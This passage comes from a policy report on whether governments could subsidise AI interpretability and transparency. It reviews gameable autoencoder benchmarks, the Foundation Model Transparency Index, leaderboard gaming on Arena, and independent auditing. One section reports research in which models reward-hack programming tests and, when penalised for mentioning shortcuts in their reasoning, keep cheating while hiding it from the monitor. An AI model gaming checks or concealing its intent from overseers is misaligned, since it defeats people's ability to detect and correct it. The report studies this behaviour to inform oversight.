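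Simpler methods also beat autoencoders on several of the tasks. A government that paid for better autoencoders could therefore get them and still see fewer problems solved than if it had paid for solutions directly.

Developers who improve one measure can make others worse. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that extra training made autoencoders better at preserving the language model's behaviour. After this training, one type of autoencoder was better at identifying concepts and editing facts but worse at removing gender bias. Another type changed less, and partly in the opposite direction.

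Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into a single score, because any weighting would be arbitrary and would hide these trade-offs. This is a problem for a subsidy, which has to produce a single payment. Even if the subsidy set a separate price for each measure, the prices would act as weights.

### A benchmark that marked down better tools

A year after SAEBench appeared, one of its creators tested the benchmark and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures (Chanin, 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*).

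One measure is the gender-bias task. The researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, then switch off the features most closely linked to gender and measure how much of the bias goes away. For the other measure, they train a separate detector for each of several professions and check whether switching off the features for one profession damages only that profession's detector. Both sound like sensible tests of whether an autoencoder keeps different concepts apart.

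Chanin tried them on artificial data with 16,384 known features and included a perfect autoencoder built from the answer key. At the standard setting, the gender-bias measure ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test switched off 50 or more features, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores. On a real language model, both measures fell during training at some settings, as if training had made the autoencoder worse. **A government that had adopted such a measure in 2025 could have paid developers more for worse tools without anyone trying to game it.**

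Chanin also ran each measure five times on the same autoencoder to see how much the score varied by chance. The detector measure, with 50 features switched off, averaged 0.094 and had a standard deviation of 0.021. If the scores follow a bell curve, a developer that ran the test ten times and reported only the best result could expect about 0.126, a third higher, without changing anything. Doing the same with an explanation score would raise it by less than 1%. A government could prevent this by running the test itself or requiring the average of many runs.

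Noise is a bigger problem if the government pays only for the margin above a baseline. On the autoencoder Chanin tested, two single explanation scores had to differ by about 0.016 before the difference was reliable. That is small next to a score of 0.90 but more than half of the 0.03 gap between the fully trained autoencoder and Korznikov and colleagues' mildest baseline.

The most reliable score in the audit measures how well a small group of features can identify a concept, and it uses 113 datasets where an older version used five. The score hardly changed between runs. The basic method also tracked the true quality of autoencoders on the artificial data, but it separated similar designs poorly. Chanin couldn't use the artificial data to check explanation scores, because its features don't correspond to anything a language model could describe.

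### Penalising what a model writes

Anyone can read a model's visible reasoning without an autoencoder, and it is useful for catching models that cheat. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the highest-scoring kinds of attempt more common. Models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. When a model plans a shortcut, the plan often appears in its reasoning.

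In a controlled experiment in 2025, researchers at OpenAI tested penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. They first had a second model read the reasoning of a model working on programming tasks, and it caught far more cheating than a monitor that saw only the model's actions. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the training score. A little of this pressure made the model more honest and more capable. With too much, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer showed it.

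Google later found a similar effect by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

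*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these percentages from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They have different denominators. The 61% is a relative fall in how often certain words appeared, not in the number of shortcuts. Meanwhile, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of all the shortcuts the model took.

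If these signs rose in line with the actual number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training the picture would be roughly this:

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 | +26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 | about four times as many |

An official who counted suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement, even though the model was probably cheating more. But most shortcuts were still visible in the reasoning at the end of training, so a person who read it carefully would have caught them.

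In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned cheating at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning cheating, but not that it caused the extra shortcuts, which ordinary training might have produced anyway. According to Dragan and Popa, the run illustrates why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

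A model's reasoning can also become misleading without a penalty aimed at it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on open models with a common training setting that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. With that setting on, models learned to cheat while writing as if they were honestly solving the problem. A developer could therefore cause misleading reasoning unintentionally.

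Rewarding honesty directly seems more promising. In preliminary tests related to that work, rewarding faithful reasoning brought its share to about 100%. But someone has to know when the reasoning is faithful. Researchers can tell on tasks where they know what cheating looks like. On other tasks, the model might learn only to look faithful.

Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, can control the content of its visible reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for that ability didn't exist yet. Subsidy rules written at the time would probably not have covered that ability.

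Paying for clean-looking reasoning could do more harm than paying for a useless explanation score. In the worked incentive model, surface effort wasted the developer's money but was otherwise harmless. Surface effort to make reasoning look clean would also destroy evidence that people already use to catch cheating, so it would leave the public worse off.

### Models built to be readable

Developers can also make the model itself easier to understand, and OpenAI has tried this on a small scale. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a person to trace, while a neuron in an ordinary model has a great many.

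Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code, then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task to a set standard with the rest of the model frozen at its average values. They measured transparency by the average number of connections in these circuits, with fewer being better.

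The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another recorded which kind it was, and a later part of the model copied that information to the end of the text.

The search for a small circuit might find parts that can do a task but that the model doesn't normally use. So Gao and colleagues also did the reverse, disabling the circuit and leaving everything else intact, and performance on the tasks collapsed.

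They also used a circuit to predict a mistake by the model. The model had to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another list. The circuit did this by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. If that explanation was right, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause the wrong answer. Very long lists did cause this mistake, both in the isolated circuit and in the complete model. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

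The researchers correctly predicted a failure from the model's internals, which shows real insight. None of the autoencoder scores requires a comparable prediction. But Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits this closely, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. They only partly understood how the third one worked. They also say that circuit size is only a proxy for how well people can understand a model.

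A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. For a model of a given size, setting more of its weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model bigger improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones.

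No plausible subsidy would persuade a company to sell a chatbot that costs 100 times as much to run. A company might instead build a small, readable model to show examiners while still selling an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues have taken a first step towards using such a model to understand an ordinary one. They trained sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text and carried the change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A test on a different task had a weaker effect.

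A follow-up paper from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. A subsidy would have to define this measure carefully. A weight of zero needs no explanation, so if 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, a score for the share of weights explained would be 99.9% before anyone had studied the model.

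### Which measures look easy to inflate

None of these experiments involved a developer that earned money from its score. Heap and colleagues randomised their models to test the measure, and Google's penalty was a mistake. The experiments show that a score can rise without real insight, but they don't show that a paid developer would raise its score this way.

Some ways to get a high score would also be riskier than others for a real company. Submitting a random model as a finished product would be falsification, and a customer would notice at once that it wrote nonsense. Choosing the autoencoder design with the best explanation score would be legal, and the engineers who did it might believe they were improving their tools.

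| Measure | How easy it looks to inflate | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score | Easy | Also testing the design on artificial data with known features |
| Automated explanation score | Easy, especially for large models | Paying only for the margin above a randomised baseline |
| Gender-bias and profession-detector tasks | Easy, and sometimes wrong without any gaming | Replacing them |
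| Identifying concepts across many datasets | Moderate | Using concepts that the developer hasn't seen |
| Absence of cheating in visible reasoning | Easy, and harmful | Leaving it out of both the payment and the training |
| Circuit size | Moderate | Letting examiners choose the tasks and the model, and disabling the circuit to check it |
| Correct predictions about new inputs | Hard | Having examiners choose the inputs after the developer commits to its explanation |

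The ratings are judgements, and the last one rests on very little evidence. Gao and colleagues predicted the failures of small models on simple tasks, and nobody was trying to fool them. A developer could also predict many of its model's answers by running the model on similar inputs, without understanding its internals. Examiners would need to choose inputs on which the model behaves unexpectedly, as happened with the long lists. Planted-fault tests have a similar problem, because a developer might find the fault from the model's behaviour alone.

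The measures that are easiest to inflate are also among the cheapest to run. A computer can grade thousands of explanations overnight, while each of Gao and colleagues' circuits took about a day of skilled work. At that rate, checking a thousand circuits would take one person about four years. A subsidy programme worth tens of millions of dollars could afford that if the circuits in commercial models were as small. But Gao and colleagues expect them to be extremely large and complicated, even under optimistic assumptions, and think people may need AI to make sense of them. If so, examiners would also have to check the AI's explanations.

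## Public scoring of AI developers

Public rankings of AI developers resemble a subsidy more than laboratory experiments do, because a good result can win a company customers and a bad one can embarrass it. Two rankings have run long enough to show how developers respond. One grades companies on what they disclose, and the other ranks their chatbots by popular vote.

### How the Transparency Index works

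The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. The researchers who run it, at Stanford and other universities, ask 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what a company discloses. The company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 indicators on what went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on what happens after release. One indicator is whether the company discloses what the model cost to build, and another is whether it has a published policy for protecting whistleblowers.

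The team asks each company to write a report answering every question. If a company declines, the team searches its public documents for answers. In 2025, an AI agent helped with this search. Two researchers score each answer separately, and in 2025 they agreed on 89% of the scores. The company then sees its draft score and can correct or add to its answers.

In 2025 these replies raised the average score by almost 10 points, and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs gained 19. The models hadn't changed in those few weeks. Some of the gain came from new information and some from clearer wording, but a subsidy paid per point would have rewarded both equally.

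### Why the average rose and then fell

| Edition | Developers | Who wrote the reports | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The Index team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 companies, and the team for the other 6 | 41 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the same 100 indicators as the year before, so changes to the indicators can't explain the rise in scores. The main change was that companies could publish new information in their reports, and they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators each. These disclosures account for much of the improvement.

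This is the best evidence that public scoring can get developers to disclose more without being paid. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used, but other answers were easy to give, such as a statement that they had not used human workers to create training data. The companies had all agreed to take part, so they were probably more willing to disclose than the five the team had contacted without success.

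In 2025 the Index's average score fell by 17 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The researchers announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). But that year they also changed the questions, the list of companies and how they collected some of the evidence.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much the list of companies mattered.

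| Group of developers | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 scored in 2024 | 58 | |
| The nine that the team scored again in 2025, with their 2024 scores | about 55 | −3 |
| The same nine, with their 2025 scores | 49 | −6 |
| Those nine plus four newcomers | 41 | −8 |

**About two thirds of the fall came from scoring different companies.** The newly added companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. They may have been just as secretive before they were scored.

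Most of the remaining 6 points came from two companies, Mistral and Anthropic, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points and Anthropic lost 5. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell by less than 2 points on average. Mistral's loss also reflected a change in what it released. Anyone could download its 2024 flagship model, but not its 2025 one.

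The effect of the new questions is harder to isolate. Of the 100 indicators, 9 stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. The team deliberately made some indicators stricter, so a company could have disclosed more than before and still lost points. It relaxed others, for example by asking only about a company's five largest data sources rather than all of them.

The averages also hide large changes in individual companies' scores. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. Some companies became less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs said that it trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, but neither company gave the equivalent information for its 2025 model.

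Participation also fell. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, but only 30% did in 2025. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't regard itself as an AI developer. A subsidy would give companies a stronger reason to report, but also to overstate their transparency.

Wan and colleagues published the 2025 edition in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. There appears to be no 2026 edition yet, so it is unclear whether the low average was the start of a trend.

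### What a point is worth

A point means that a company has disclosed something, but doesn't guarantee that the information is true or usable. Until 2025, a developer could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation". Wan and colleagues concede that such answers weren't useful, and the new indicator requires the developer to state which capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

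Answers to the indicator on cost can be hard to check. Only IBM and Writer satisfied it. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, made up of $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for three kinds of training and experiments. Writer put its cost at $7 million to $8 million. The figures are useful if they are right, but outsiders would find it very difficult to estimate the cost themselves, so a company that invented a plausible number would probably have earned the same point.

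IBM's answer on risk is easier to check. It reported scores between 0.81 and 0.87 for avoiding seven kinds of harm, such as deception and leaking personal information, where higher is better. It was also the only company to release the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat its risk tests. A customer still can't tell from the scores alone whether the model is safe enough. The results that Wan and colleagues quote are labelled Granite 3.0, although the Index scored Granite 3.3. There may be an innocent reason, but someone deciding whether to pay for the answer would need to ask why.

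The 2025 edition was the first to give companies a sample answer for each question. IBM, which received the top score, copied the sample's format in almost every answer. This made its report easier to compare with others and doesn't suggest that the content was false. But it shows that IBM had carefully studied what the examiners wanted, and any company paid for each point would do the same.

Companies can also earn points for information they don't have. If a developer says that it can't answer and names the business that could, the team generally awards the point. The name helps researchers, but much less than the answer would. IBM and Writer both said they lacked important information about how customers use their models, yet they had the two highest scores on usage data, at 80% and 100%.

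Some of the disclosures seem valuable. An earlier study found that, of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their model weights from theft, 11 had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, partly because the Index had prompted them to.

But none of the 100 indicators measures whether a developer understands how its model works, so a company could score 100 without that understanding.

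### Why large companies stay in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group concerned with AI safety. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the companies coordinate their answers.

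This explanation is plausible, but five companies are too few to prove it. Reputation evidently didn't keep xAI or Midjourney out of last place, and it didn't stop Meta from falling from first to last among the six companies that the Index has scored every time.

Developers probably also disclose less when disclosure could harm them. Copyright holders are suing several developers over their training data, and a company that lists its sources may help the plaintiffs. Google declined to say how much computing power it had used because competitors might be able to work out its methods. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary.

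Customers can change this calculation. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the legal risk of the models they buy and so want to know more about them. Amazon also aims its models at businesses, but it scored only 39.

The large companies earned many of their points from policies, such as rules for acceptable use, which they have plenty of lawyers to write. OpenAI and Anthropic each satisfied at most 3 of the 34 indicators on what went into their models. If a government paid the same amount for every point, these companies would probably write more policies long before they disclosed anything about their training data. Paying more for the difficult indicators might help, but the payment would have to exceed what secrecy is worth to the company, which could be far more than any realistic subsidy. Anthropic, for example, agreed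 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

### Private entries in a public ranking

The clearest evidence that AI developers will work to improve a public score comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website that ranks chatbots by how much people like their answers. Companies advertise their rank and journalists report it, though it doesn't measure transparency.

A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, allowing for the strength of each model's opponents. If model A has a score *d* points higher than model B, then

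chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51%.

Developers can enter unreleased models in Arena under anonymous labels. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 such variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Arena published scores only for models that developers later released. A company could therefore enter many versions, release the one with the highest score and keep the other scores private.

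As with the noisy autoencoder scores, reporting only the best result raises the score even if all the versions are equally good. If each version's true score is 1,200 and luck typically moves the result by about 10 points, the best of 27 will score about 1,220 on average. Singh, Nan and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

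Arena replied that this difference was within the published margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks its best result benefits from that kind of error.

The size of the advantage is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. Its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* simulated identical models and found a much smaller effect. Arena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says the gain disappears as people cast new votes.

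Arena's estimate is reasonable for the effect of luck alone. But companies don't normally test identical models, and a version that voters like better will keep its advantage however many votes come in. Two different versions of a larger model entered by Singh, Nan and colleagues scored 1,097 and 1,059. Arena regards this kind of selection as a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. That depends on whether the version voters prefer is also better for other purposes.

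A training experiment suggests it may not be. Singh, Nan and colleagues trained three versions of a model, changing only the share of training data that came from Arena.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against a rival model on Arena-style questions | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed about the same or got slightly worse. This looks like test preparation. Arena points out that the questions came from a fixed set of 500 and that an AI did the judging, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site. The general knowledge test is a multiple-choice exam, which might miss real improvements in conversation. Still, live questions give only limited protection against test preparation. About 7% of the questions visitors asked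 in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, and the largest developers see far more of the live questions than anyone else. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena was defending its own ranking. Arena says that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many as the site had room for. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first replies on social media ignored the main point. He argued that the site encourages companies to game it if they can hide their worse results.

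Meta went further with Llama 4. The version of its Maverick model in the ranking was not the one the public could download. Arena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a model customised to appeal to human voters. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

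A developer would be falsifying its results if it presented those of a specially prepared model as those of its public one. Meta could say in its defence that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". If money had depended on the ranking, that word might have led to years of legal dispute.

Arena has since tightened its rules. LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, adopted a policy in May 2025 that marks a score "provisional" if the developer tested more than 10 models in parallel. The label stays until people have cast 2,000 new votes. A company that tests exactly 10 at a time avoids it. The policy still let developers withdraw a model and keep its score private, which Singh, Nan and colleagues had asked Arena to forbid. In a policy updated in April 2026, Arena (2026) requires developers that get an early score to confirm in writing that the model they tested is identical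 to the one they will release. If it isn't, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test the public version.

### Late and thin documentation

Companies also decide when to publish information about a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling the release experimental, but didn't publish a model card until about three weeks later. Critics complained that the card included too little information about safety testing.

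The 2025 Index found that only four of the 13 companies, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, tested their model's risks before release and reported the results at release. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and design, although most of them publish model cards or technical reports.

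A late card can still help researchers, but it can't help people decide whether to start using the model. A subsidy that required documentation without setting a deadline would pay as much for a card published months after release as for one published the same day. A deadline would need a definition of release that covers "experimental" and "preview" versions, since millions of people may use these.

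Developers of "open" models don't necessarily disclose much either. Companies that let anyone download their models' weights scored higher in the Index on average, but three of the best known, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged only 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the training data details required by the standard definition of open-source AI. A tax credit for "open" models would therefore reward companies for releasing weights, but perhaps not for disclosing much else.

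### What the law already requires

Some disclosure is now compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

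Unlike the Index, the law also covers whether some of these statements are true. It prohibits materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, and large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That penalty could deter an outright lie, though it is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The law does little about reports that are accurate but uninformative. It also exempts access that a company gives mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company might argue that an "experimental" release is exempt.

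The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models, using an official template. Most of the other documentation it requires goes to regulators or to businesses that build on the model, not to the public. These duties took effect in August 2025, with penalties due to start a year later. An accompanying code of practice encourages companies to publish more but doesn't require it.

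Companies that had signed the code scored 11 points higher in the 2025 Index than those that hadn't. The code is unlikely to be the reason, because it came out halfway through the scoring and more open companies may have been more willing to sign. Wan and colleagues do expect the compulsory data summaries to raise scores in future editions. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the code.

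A subsidy would have to reward more than these laws already require. If a government paid for a training-data summary that European law requires, the company would collect money for a document it had to publish anyway. Officials would also need to update the subsidy's baseline whenever the law changed.

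## Who should do the measuring: evidence from auditors

Carmakers paid the laboratories that rated their cars, and British insulation installers often hired their own assessors. Neither case shows how much difference an independent checker would have made, but a field experiment in Gujarat, India, tested this with pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half of 473 factories, then measured the auditors' honesty and the factories' pollution.

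### An audit that cost less than the measurements

Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, the factory chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the air and wastewater, and sent their report to the factory and the state regulator.

Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audit results were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. They couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificate for a false report. But factories reported paying only about $480 for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly $800 at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study. Some auditors were evidently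 not taking all the samples.

### What the researchers changed

In the experiment, 240 factories kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator made four changes during 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed $900, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited these factories themselves.
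4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories audited under the old system. The auditors there didn't know this might happen, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both sets of rules.

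### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for dust from boiler chimneys. They placed 73% in a narrow band between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When the colleges repeated the readings, they found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. The auditors' readings bunched much as refrigerators did at the Energy Star line, but here the repeat readings show that the auditors made up the pattern. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

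**The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.** Some auditors still reported falsely low readings. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Several auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come from better auditors joining the scheme.

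About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that several of the economists belong to, reports a 28% reduction. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping the readings because those factories had long records of violations.

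The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times. Honest audits changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on the results. An AI subsidy could apply pressure more evenly by making every payment depend on the audit.

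Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300, though they stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Which of the changes mattered

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, because 473 factories were too few to test each one separately. The bonus began a year after the other three, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. When it began, reported pollution at the factories under the new rules, which had been falling steadily, rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so something else that changed at the start of that year could have caused the rise.

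Weaker evidence suggests that the repeat checks had a separate effect. Auditors reported more accurately at factories under the old system after a college had recently rechecked one of their clients.

Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little. Taking the measurements properly cost an auditor about $520 more per factory than skipping them, while the new fee was only about $420 higher than the old one. An auditor interested only in money could have taken the fee and invented the readings as before. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. For example, if factories can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when somebody occasionally checks the auditors' work.

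Gujarat later adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which funded the research, the regulator in 2012 approved random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and introduced them in January 2015. Software now picks the auditor at random, according to J-PAL's case study, so officials can't choose one either. The factories pay the fixed fee themselves, so the scheme doesn't need a public fund as long as the client can't negotiate the price or pick the auditor.

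However, the package's adoption doesn't show that the experiment's results would replicate. J-PAL reports no second randomised trial of the package and no figures on how honest the audits have been since 2015. The original experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the rechecking colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### Who chooses, pays and edits AI evaluators

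AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories once did. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed under a voluntary White House accord to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

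Anthropic has given outside evaluators the most access. In October 2026 it let six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the principle that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove sensitive details.

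That power matters in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

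An evaluator may still publicly disagree with the client that chose it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Few auditors under Gujarat's old system would have risked writing that about a client. But one disagreement doesn't show how often evaluators soften their findings. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR isn't independent enough, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

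OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November 2026: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine the methods meant to control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the limits it worked under. Transluce has only six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

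Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. A developer that sets the scope of an evaluation can keep an honest evaluator from finding a problem without editing the report.

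Money can also reach evaluators indirectly. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 it received 6% of its revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unconditional donations. It took no money from the companies themselves and, as of early November 2026, had done no paid evaluations. Staff with a significant financial interest in a developer can't evaluate that developer's systems. Even so, Transluce is now assessing OpenAI after getting nearly a third of its 2025 revenue from employees of one of OpenAI's main competitors. The donors may want nothing in return, but losing them would be costly for Transluce.

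Transluce wrote this policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that requires evaluators, among other things, to publish and implement a policy on conflicts of interest. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a result, but it doesn't remove the conflict. In Gujarat, everyone knew that factories paid their own auditors, and the auditors still falsified their readings.

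### A clearinghouse for AI evaluations

The American proposal closest to the Gujarat system is the Federation of American Scientists' September 2026 memo, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. It recommends a federal clearinghouse that would oversee AI audit firms, accredit them against minimum standards, help finance them and assign them to audits.

| Gujarat experiment | Proposed clearinghouse |
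|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | A neutral intermediary assigns them |
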